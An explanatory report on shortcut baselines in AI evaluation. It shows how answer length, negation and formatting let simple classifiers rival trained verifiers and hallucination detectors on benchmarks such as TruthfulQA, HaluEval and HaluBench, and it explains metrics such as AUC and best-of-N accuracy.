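# Shortcut baselines on AI benchmarks: when answer length and formatting score as well as trained verifiers

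## What is a shortcut baseline, and how is it compared with a trained verifier?

TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each question with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier to separate the true answers from the false ones with 68.9% accuracy. The classifier was given six countable properties of each answer, but not the question.

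A shortcut baseline is any rule or small classifier that relies only on surface features, meaning properties of a text that a program can count without understanding it, such as words, negations, headings and line breaks. It can be as simple as the rule "longer answers are wrong" or it can be a statistical model that weighs half a dozen such counts. Researchers compare it with trained verifiers, the systems meant to check whether answers are right, by running both on the same benchmark with the same metric. If the results are close, a high score on that benchmark does not necessarily reflect the ability the benchmark is named for.

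### The systems under comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or recorded human judgements, plus a scoring rule. A leaderboard ranks systems by their benchmark scores. This report is mostly about benchmarks for systems that grade answers, though many benchmarks rank models that produce answers.

Such a grader is generally called a verifier. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define it as a function that takes a question and a response and returns a score. Near-perfect verifiers exist for a few kinds of problem. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, is one, but it can only check mathematics that someone has written in its language. For other problems, developers use reward models and LLM judges, which are noisier.

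A reward model learns from preferences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe: each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person, another model or an automatic check. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the probability that response A is the chosen one is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

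Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include correctness. If the annotators picked the longer response in most pairs, a model that adds points for length will fit their choices better than one that does not.

An LLM judge is a general language model given grading instructions, and it needs no extra training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known example of these instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt asks the judge to compare two responses and includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," evidently because the people who wrote it expected length to be a problem.

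A trained verifier learns to score solutions from labelled examples. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, built one for mathematics. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a small network to score the right solutions above the wrong ones for the same problem. A rule-based program marked the solutions first, then an LLM judge reviewed the unresolved cases and changed about 3% of roughly 255,000 labels, nearly all from wrong to right. The network is unusual in taking as input the internal activations of the model that wrote the solution instead of the text, but its training procedure is typical.

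Trained verifiers are different from two simpler kinds of system, confidence scores and untrained detectors. Confidence scores measure the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text. Untrained detectors combine such signals into a warning without learning from labelled examples. Much of the work on hallucination detectors (systems that flag false or unsupported statements) concerns these simpler systems, and a word count that performs as well as one of them may still perform worse than a trained verifier.

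### Accuracy on pairs

The simplest way to test a grader is to give it a right and a wrong answer to the same question and count how often the right one gets the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, works this way, so random guessing scores 50%. Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, compares one good response with three bad ones, partly because this lowers the random score to 25% and leaves more room between guessing and a strong model.

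The extra wrong answers also make the task harder, so scores from the two formats can't be compared directly. *RMGAP* (2026), which reports both kinds of accuracy for reward models, calls the many-answer version stricter because ranking even one bad response above the good one fails the whole item. If a grader gets each single comparison right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pick the one good response out of four 73% of the time, and out of eight 48% of the time.

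### AUC

Many benchmarks hold a pool of right and wrong answers instead of pairs, and the verifier scores each answer. The usual measure is then AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It is easy to work out by hand. Take three correct answers of 2, 3 and 5 words, and three wrong ones of 4, 9 and 12 words. The rule is "longer means wrong". Setting every correct answer against every wrong one gives nine pairs:

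- The 2-word answer is shorter than all three wrong answers, so the rule orders 3 pairs correctly.
- The 3-word answer is also shorter than all three, which adds 3 more.
- The 5-word answer is shorter than the 9- and 12-word ones but longer than the 4-word one, which adds 2.

That makes 8 pairs out of 9, an AUC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

AUC is more useful than accuracy here because it does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 90% of a pool is correct, a program that labels everything correct has 90% accuracy, but its AUC is 0.5 because all its scores are tied. When Namjoo and colleagues applied their classifier to other datasets, its accuracy on two of them, OpenBookQA and SelfCheckGPT, was high but about the same as always guessing the more common label. They treat AUC as their main measure for that reason.

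AUC can also mislead when the pool mixes several questions. Suppose an easy question has three right answers and one wrong, all 10 words long, and a hard question has one right answer and three wrong, all 30 words long. Within either question, length can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5. But if all eight answers are pooled, "longer means wrong" reaches an AUC of 0.75, only because the hard question has longer answers and more wrong ones. A within-question comparison avoids this by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same question. Li and Zhu do this for their verifier, computing an AUC for each problem and then averaging.

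### Best-of-N accuracy

The third measure, best-of-N accuracy, is based on how developers use verifiers. A model samples N answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and the top-scoring one is the final answer. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of questions for which the final answer is right.

Selection accuracy means little on its own, because much of it can come from the model that wrote the answers. In Li and Zhu's test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a small model wrote eight solutions per problem. A verifier that read only the text selected a correct solution 82.2% of the time. Its within-question AUC was 0.519, barely better than ordering the solutions at random, so a random pick must have been nearly as accurate. Their best verifier, which read internal activations, had an AUC of 0.724 and an accuracy of 86.9%.

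To interpret best-of-N accuracy, we need a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy of a random pick, which on average equals that of a single sample. The ceiling, usually called Pass@N or Pass@K, is the share of questions for which at least one of the N answers is correct. No selection rule can beat it, because a verifier cannot choose a correct answer that the model never produced. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the distance between this ceiling and a verifier's accuracy the "generation-verification gap". Computing the ceiling requires the true labels, as *FUSE* (2026) notes in its list of baselines, so it is useful for comparison but cannot be deployed as a selection method.

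For a single question the ceiling has a simple formula, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses as its starting point. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.3 and N = 8, the ceiling is 94% and the floor is 30%. But the ceiling has to be calculated for each question and then averaged. Suppose p is 0.6 on half of the questions and zero on the rest. The floor is still 30%, but the ceiling drops to 50%, because drawing more samples never produces a correct answer where p is zero. A verifier that scores 45% has covered three quarters of the distance from floor to ceiling on this benchmark, but would have covered less than a quarter if p were 0.3 on every question.

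Some researchers drop questions where the choice of answer can't affect the score. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer among 32 samples, so a perfect verifier would score 100%. Picking an answer at random scores 56.1% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 63.8% on GSM8K. The paper's verifier scores 96.9% and 76.5%, about 41 and 13 points higher. Without the random-pick scores for comparison, the GSM8K result could look stronger than it is.

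Sampling more answers does not always help, either. *SPRM* (2026) reports that on CollegeMath, as the number of candidate answers grows from 2 to 64, the ceiling rises from 70.9% to 89.0%, but the accuracy of Math-Shepherd, a trained reward model that scores solutions step by step, falls from 60.5% to 57.0%. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores highly. Majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, rises from 58.8% to 72.0%. It takes little compute and is a strong baseline here, but this report does not count it as a shortcut baseline because it uses agreement between answers and ignores their surface features.

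### Why chance is too low a bar

Suppose someone trains a verifier on data like the six answers above and reports an AUC of 0.90. That looks strong compared with chance, which is 0.50, but word count alone scores 0.89, so counting words gives nearly all of the same improvement. Testing whether the verifier adds anything to length requires comparing it with word count, not just with chance.

A trained verifier can also outperform a shortcut baseline. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested several kinds of system on the same sentences from RAGTruth. This benchmark contains answers written from source documents, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages.

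| System | Kind | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shortcut baseline | 0.548 |
| Perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) | Confidence score | 0.657 |
| Change in the sentence's probability when the source is removed | Untrained detector | 0.745 |
| MiniCheck, reading the full source | Trained verifier | 0.831 |
| Language model prompted to grade each sentence | LLM judge | 0.853 |

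Length is close to useless here, so it alone cannot explain the trained verifier's 0.831. Bouke's table also shows why each kind of system needs its own row. A shortcut that scored 0.75 would have matched the untrained detector but still fallen well short of MiniCheck.

The baseline that a trained verifier should be compared with can score very differently on two benchmarks, even when the systems being tested are the same. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a rule called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours the longer response, in the same tables as trained reward models. One test used about 16,000 pairs of responses on which visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, had voted. The length rule matched the voters' choice 59.8% of the time, and the best trained reward model did so 66.6% of the time. Five trained reward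 models did worse than the rule, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, whose 59.3% is about nine points above chance but half a point below the rule.

Frick and colleagues also built pairs in which one response was verifiably correct and the other was not. On these pairs, the length rule dropped to 46%, while Nemotron scored 61% and the best reward model 69%. Nemotron's scores therefore depended on something other than length, which the voting data alone could not have shown.

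A score below chance is also worth checking, because the opposite rule may score well. On the programming problems in that set, the rule "longer is better" was right only 31% of the time. Ties aside, "shorter is better" would be right about 69% of the time, ahead of every reward model and LLM judge in the table except one. But choosing the direction after looking at the labels gives the rule an unfair advantage. A fair baseline fixes its direction in advance or learns it from examples outside the test set. Bouke also keeps all text from one source document on the same side of the split, since a classifier can otherwise gain an advantage from training on wording that reappears in the test set.

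### How length and formatting come to track the label

Shortcut baselines work when right and wrong answers differ on the surface, as they often do. The person or model that wrote a benchmark's wrong answers may have made them longer or more elaborate than the right ones. Language models may also write longer, more hedged answers when they are uncertain, which makes their mistakes longer. The label may come from an automatic metric that is affected by length or layout. If the label records a preference, the human or LLM judge may favor long, tidy answers. The benchmark's creators may also have collected right and wrong answers from sources that format them differently. Researchers call it leakage when features that should be irrelevant carry information about the correct label. But if a model writes more when it is uncertain, a long answer may be a real sign of error, and a verifier that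 uses length is not obviously wrong to do so.

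## Can right answers be told from wrong ones without reading the question?

On many benchmarks, right answers can be told from wrong ones with accuracy well above chance without reading the question. Researchers usually test this with an answer-only probe, a classifier trained on the answers without the questions. If the probe beats guessing, the answers alone contain information about which ones are correct. That may be due to leakage, but some false statements are also recognisably false whatever the question was.

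### Hypothesis-only models

The test comes from natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). The best-known NLI dataset, SNLI, holds more than half a million such pairs. To build it, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The instructions gave the example of a caption about two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors," the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch.

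In natural language inference, a model labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so it should not be able to work out the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and word pairs, on only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing.

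The cause was the workers' habits. To write something that had to be true, they made the caption vaguer, replacing dogs with animals and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For something that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose, such as running to catch a stick. For something false, they often used a negation or described an incompatible activity, such as sleeping, which contradicts almost anything a person in a photograph might be doing. Length also varied with the label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of a true statement was about animals outdoors, and "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset.

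Gururangan and colleagues then tested three full NLI models, which read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the examples that fastText labelled correctly without the premise, and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the full models used the same cues, though sentences that don't follow the usual patterns may also be harder for other reasons.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar probe on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). It beat the most-common-label baseline on six and did no better on the other four. The largest gains came on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request. On SPR, which researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, six points above the best published result at the time.

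Poliak and colleagues allow that some of this success could be legitimate. One hypothesis in their collection states that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a model that knows some biology has a reason to favour entailment there whatever the premise. A model that has learned that "nobody" signals contradiction has no such excuse. To find words of the second sort, they computed how often each label accompanies a word w:

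p(label | w) = (examples with w and that label) / (examples with w).

A word whose value is close to 1 for one label is a giveaway. The same measure works on any benchmark with labelled answers.

Replacing crowd workers with language models has not solved the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI's test examples and 88% on examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4's examples apparently contain much the same patterns as the crowd workers' examples, and more consistently.

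*Adversarial NLI* (2019) had people write hypotheses that fooled an existing model. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on it, but in the last two of its three rounds, a RoBERTa model that read both the premise and the hypothesis scored about 43%, within two points of a version that read only the hypothesis. The scores were close because the examples were too hard for the full model, so a probe that matches a full model does not by itself prove heavy leakage.

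### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

TruthfulQA began in 2021 as a test of free-form answers. Many of its reference answers are paraphrases of one another, to help graders recognise a true or false reply in different wordings. It also had a multiple-choice version with one correct option and four or five incorrect ones. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the original code measured the probability the model gave to each answer separately and took the highest. Other researchers later began to show the model all the options at once, which made the paraphrases a clue, because two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong if only one option is correct.

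In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja tested how well such clues identify the right answer by applying two rules to a sample of 256 questions. The first rule discards any option that, if true, would make another option true as well. The second picks the odd one out. For example, one question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Five options involve falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love, and the sixth, correct option is that nothing happens.

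Random guessing scores 22.4% on this sample. Always picking the odd one out scores 73%, and the two rules together could in theory reach 79.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when Turner had it apply the rules without the question. The rules go beyond surface features, because spotting a paraphrase takes some understanding of language, but they don't require any knowledge of reflections or lakes.

Evans and colleagues responded with the two-option version that is now standard. They chose each incorrect answer by hand to express the misconception behind the question, and kept it close to the correct one in format and length "where possible". They also argued that the old scores were probably sound, because nearly all the models scored higher with two options, whereas models exploiting the extra options should have scored higher with more.

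That argument is weakened because random guessing also succeeds more often with two options. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With two options it scores 80%. With five options it scores 68% by guessing at random, and a test-taking trick that doubles its success rate on the questions it can't answer raises that to 76%, which is still below the two-option score.

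### Hiding the question from a language model

The new version of TruthfulQA removed the odd one out, but other clues remained. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option with the question hidden. They used a benchmark's separate training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The model picked the right answer in 83% of TruthfulQA's new pairs.

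| Benchmark | Random guess | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU draws on examinations written for people, and its options reveal relatively little about which answer is right. MMLU-Pro extends it from four options to ten, using GPT-4-Turbo to write additional wrong ones. The probe beats guessing by 31 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 on MMLU. It scored 61% on a replica of MMLU for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the growing use of machine-written options is making the problem worse.

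Their results also depend heavily on whether the model is only prompted with the answer options or fine-tuned on them. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, that other researchers selected partly to remove such shortcuts. Models prompted with only the options are less accurate on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning, though, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% when prompted with only the options and 41% after fine-tuning. These scores measure how accurately a model can answer from the options alone, but as Chandak and colleagues point out, a model that also sees the question need not use these clues.

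Leakage does not explain all of the 83%. Many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements. One says that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system, which a language model can recognise as true without seeing the question. Fine-tuning may have taught Qwen3-4B to use its knowledge of facts as well as patterns in the wording, and the score does not separate the two. Namjoo and colleagues raise the same concern about filters that remove any question a language model can answer from the options alone. They argue that, on a truthfulness benchmark, such a filter largely detects knowledge of the world.

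### The six-feature audit

The audit of TruthfulQA by Namjoo and colleagues avoids this problem by using a probe that knows nothing. It reduces each answer to six numbers, which together they call SURFACE6:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains, from a list of 14
- the rate of hedges such as "may" and "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
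- the number of distinct words divided by the total number

A logistic regression turns these into a probability that the answer is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₆z₆)),

where z₁ to z₆ are the six features, rescaled so that their units don't matter, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The new TruthfulQA file has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues divided the questions into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. They kept both answers to a question in the same group, so the classifier never trained on one answer and was tested on the other. Accuracy averaged 68.9% and AUC 0.715. When they swapped the true and false labels at random within pairs and repeated the procedure 10,000 times, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation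 of 0.017, so chance can't explain the result. The 68.9% isn't directly comparable with Qwen3-4B's 83%, because the classifier labels one answer at a time, whereas Qwen3-4B compared the two options.

To see which features mattered, they removed some and ran the audit again:

| Features removed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Opening negation | 68.9% | 0.714 |
| Number of negations | 62.5% | 0.641 |
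| Both negation features | 58.2% | 0.592 |
| Hedging | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Word count, word length and variety of words | 68.5% | 0.674 |

Most of the signal comes from negation. Removing the opening negation alone barely changes the AUC, but only because the count of negations already includes it. Removing both lowers the AUC much more than removing the count alone. Length contributes little. True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, so Evans and colleagues seem to have largely succeeded in matching length, but left a difference in wording.

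In the audit, some words appear mostly in true answers. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, so p(true | "no") is 0.80 by the measure Poliak and colleagues used. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and none of the false ones.

The classifier's 68.9% is best compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Namjoo and colleagues also compare it with the best TruthfulQA score on the public leaderboard llm-stats, which was 66.9% in May 2026, though they acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. Models on the leaderboard are scored on their answers to the questions, while the classifier never receives a question. The classifier was trained on TruthfulQA's labels, and models taking the test normally are not. The leading entry on the leaderboard was a small model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. Evans and colleagues had already judged in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet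 was probably close to human performance on the two-option version.

### Is negation a fair clue?

A good objection to counting negation as leakage is that TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so the truthful reply is often "no" or "nothing". Examples include whether water can be turned into wine and what happens when you swallow a watermelon seed. On this view, the classifier has learned a real feature of truthful answers to such questions, and removing the negations would make true answers unnatural.

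Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often appropriate and say that the importance of negation needs careful interpretation. But they argue that people use TruthfulQA as a general measure of whether models can tell truth from falsehood, and that a test used this way should not make so much information available from wording alone. Their argument is reasonable for that use. In a test limited to debunking myths, however, a high rate of "no" among the true answers follows from the subject. The high rate becomes a problem when someone uses the score as evidence about truthfulness in general, because a grader can then earn credit for preferring denials.

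They also tested whether systems trained on TruthfulQA learn to rely on style. They used a language model to help write 131 new question-and-answer pairs about misconceptions, with the usual style reversed. The true answers were short positive statements, and the false ones were longer and full of negations and hedges. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong, as intended. The results for classifiers trained on TruthfulQA using language models' internal representations are more informative, because these classifiers could in principle have drawn on knowledge. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs, and the one based on Phi-3.5-mini in 43.5%. On 131 ordinary factual questions, written without regard to style, the same classifiers scored 63.4% and 61.1%.

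A score well below 50% means that the style of the false answers misled the classifier. However, some other classifiers, such as one based on Qwen2.5-3B, stayed above 50% on the reversed pairs. The contorted wording of the reversed sentences may also have confused the classifiers, since the writer had to fit two or three negations into a claim that still asserted the myth.

### Thirteen other benchmarks

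Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on thirteen more datasets. For those without question-and-answer pairs, they used whatever text carried the label, such as the claim in a fact-checking dataset or the hypothesis in NLI. A selection:

| Dataset | What it tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Detecting hallucinated answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Detecting medical hallucinations | 0.821 |
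| TruthfulQA, two options | Common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Inference | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Checking claims | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

The two highest scores are on benchmarks where a language model wrote the wrong answers. MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical abstract with a hallucinated alternative. Word count alone reaches an AUC of 0.710 on MedHallu, so the other features raise the score considerably.

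SNLI scores surprisingly low, given that models that see only the hypothesis label two thirds of it correctly. But those models could learn from particular words such as "outdoors" and "sleeping", while the six features count only negations and hedges. A low AUC from this audit rules out only the patterns these features can express.

Even a much stronger answer-only probe can miss a flaw. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a deliberately broken version of SNLI, in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the label itself replaces the premise. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because identical inputs have different labels, but any model that reads the premise can find the answer there. The near-chance results for BoolQ and PIQA are evidence against shortcuts based on these six features, but other shortcuts may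 exist.

### From HaluEval to HaluBench

HaluEval QA is the extreme case because its wrong answers average 11.2 words and its right ones 2.3. The right answers come from HotpotQA, an older question-answering dataset, and are usually a name or a short phrase. ChatGPT generated the wrong ones, as *HaluEval* (2023) describes, and they tend to be full sentences. When the question is which city contains two New York skyscrapers, the hallucinated answer takes 13 words to name both buildings and place them in Albany, while the right city can be given in two or three. Without the features for length and word variety, the audit's AUC drops from 0.973 to 0.544.

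Detecting hallucinated answers in HaluEval hardly requires a full classifier. Turner and Kurzeja found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. They chose the threshold using the labels, but fitting one threshold to thousands of answers gives little unfair advantage. Turner advised against using HaluEval at all.

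The flaw has since spread to HaluBench, a test of whether answers are faithful to a source text. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark along with a trained verifier for the same task, also called Lynx. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items verbatim from HaluEval QA, with their original labels. On those 10,000, the six-feature classifier reaches an AUC of 0.971 without reading the question or the source.

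Ravi and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUC, so the comparison needs some care. The closest equivalent is the classifier's accuracy on the whole of HaluEval QA, which supplied the items:

| System | Kind | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURFACE6 | Shortcut baseline | All of HaluEval QA | 94.4% |
| Lynx (70B) | Trained verifier | HaluEval items in HaluBench | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | HaluEval items in HaluBench | 87.9% |
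| Lynx (8B) | Trained verifier | HaluEval items in HaluBench | 85.7% |

The shortcut scores about six points higher than the best verifier, but it trained on HaluEval's labels and could learn that long answers are wrong there. Lynx trained on 2,400 examples from four other datasets and could not learn this, so its lower score does not make it a worse verifier than a word count. However, a score of 88% on these items can't establish that a system checks answers against the source, since a system that never reads the source can score higher.

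Part of the gap may come from Lynx being right where HaluEval's labels are wrong. HaluEval labels an answer as hallucinated because ChatGPT was instructed to hallucinate when writing it. If ChatGPT occasionally wrote a correct answer anyway, a careful verifier would accept it and score lower on it than a length rule, which would reject it.

How much the flaw affects HaluBench's overall score depends on how the results are averaged. HaluEval items make up 67% of the benchmark, but the overall figures that Ravi and colleagues report, such as 87.4% for the larger Lynx, are simple averages over six component datasets, so HaluEval counts for only one sixth. A shortcut that was right 94.4% of the time on the HaluEval items and half the time on everything else would score 57% by their method and about 80% if all the items were pooled.

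The HaluEval items also separate strong systems from weak ones poorly. *Bi'an* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 86.9 on HaluEval QA and that Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with no special training for the task, scored 86.4. On FinanceBench, another part of HaluBench, the same two models scored 85.7 and 59.5.

Researchers still use these items to compare detectors. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and explain hallucinations, and they report in their abstract that it outperforms earlier detection models on HaluEval. The version they used has 5,010 hallucinated answers and 4,990 faithful ones, so always guessing the more common label scores 50.1%. Almost any detector looks good next to that baseline, which is far lower than the 93% that Turner and Kurzeja got by counting characters.

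## Does answer length detect hallucinations as well as purpose-built detectors?

On short factual questions, answer length detects hallucinations about as well as several untrained, purpose-built detectors. Trained verifiers that check each sentence against its source do far better than length. Most of the evidence comes from models' ordinary answers, whereas ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's long wrong answers on request.

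### How untrained detectors work

Untrained detectors rely on signs that a model was unsure of its answer. The simplest sign is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own words. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give the usual formula. If an answer has L tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_L, then

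perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L).

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if each has a probability of 0.1. Dividing by L, the number of tokens, keeps long answers from scoring higher just because they are long.

Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers to the same question. A natural language inference model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one meaning. If the answers in group c have a total probability of p(c), the semantic entropy is

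−Σ p(c) log p(c).

It is zero when all the samples mean the same thing, and 0.69 when they are split evenly between two meanings.

Eigenscore also compares several samples, but it uses the model's hidden states, the internal values the model computes while writing. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), the score measures how much these states vary across the samples. More variation indicates more uncertainty.

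### Three length scores

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared these detectors with three length scores. Len is the length of a single answer, Mean-Len is the average length of several sampled answers, and Std-Len is the standard deviation of their lengths.

The experiment used about 11,600 questions from three datasets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, answered each question ten times with high randomness and once with very little. GPT-4o-mini compared the low-randomness answer, which was the one being tested, with the reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations. In the few-shot version, the prompt included five sample questions with answers of one or two words.

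These are the few-shot AUCs, averaged over the three datasets:

| Score | Kind | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Confidence score | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | Untrained detector | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | Untrained detector | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Std-Len | Shortcut baseline | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Mean-Len | Shortcut baseline | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Len | Shortcut baseline | 0.671 | 0.693 |

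The best length score is within about 0.02 of semantic entropy's score on both models and slightly above Eigenscore's. None of these detectors is a trained verifier, so the table can't show that length matches one.

The comparison also slightly overstates how well length performs, because it uses the best length score for each model, and that score differs between models. Std-Len is the best of the three on Llama and the worst on Mistral. Mean-Len, if chosen in advance for both models, would have trailed semantic entropy by 0.052 on Llama and 0.019 on Mistral. Every AUC that Janiak and colleagues report is also at least 0.5, even for scores that carry almost no information, so they may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the labels.

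Std-Len needs as many samples as semantic entropy does, so it is not much of a shortcut in practice. It also measures something similar. For example, both scores are zero if a model answers "Paris" ten times. On short answers, a crude check of whether samples agree can work as well as a sophisticated one. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested a score based on word overlap between samples, using 200 TriviaQA questions per model. On Llama-3.2-3B, its AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.691 for semantic entropy. On Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 0.873 and 0.892.

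Refusals may explain part of Llama's result. A sentence explaining that the model lacks the information to answer is much longer than "Paris", so a length score can flag it without detecting any false statement. In the few-shot setting, Llama refused 692 NQ-Open questions and 924 SQuAD questions, roughly a quarter of the answers that counted as hallucinations on each dataset. Refusals can't explain much of Mistral's result, because Mistral refused only 11 questions on TriviaQA, where Len had its highest AUC, 0.729.

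Janiak and colleagues suggest that false answers run longer because models add context to keep them coherent and one mistake leads to others. A simpler possible explanation is that some questions are harder and also call for longer answers. Each question contributes only one tested answer, so the AUC compares answers to different questions. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would rule this explanation out.

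They also found that Eigenscore's correlation with answer length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Eigenscore may be largely a compute-intensive way to measure length. The correlation doesn't prove this, because uncertainty could make a model's answers both longer and more varied.

### Labels that penalise long answers

GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for the results above. Many earlier studies of hallucination detectors used ROUGE-L instead, a word-overlap score designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that series has m words, the answer a words and the reference r words, the version in common use is

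ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (a + r).

Researchers then pick a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and label any answer that scores below it a hallucination. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, who used 0.3, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. The reference answer was "1813". The two share one word, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

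Since m can't exceed r, an answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference always scores below 0.3 and is labeled a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, the rule labels every answer of six or more words a hallucination, whatever its content. But a short wrong answer can pass, as "23 episodes" does by scoring 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

The damage is greatest when models write full sentences. Without sample answers in the prompt, Mistral got 7.8% of NQ-Open questions right according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to GPT-4o-mini. These are its average AUCs over the three datasets in that zero-shot setting:

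| Score | ROUGE labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Len | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

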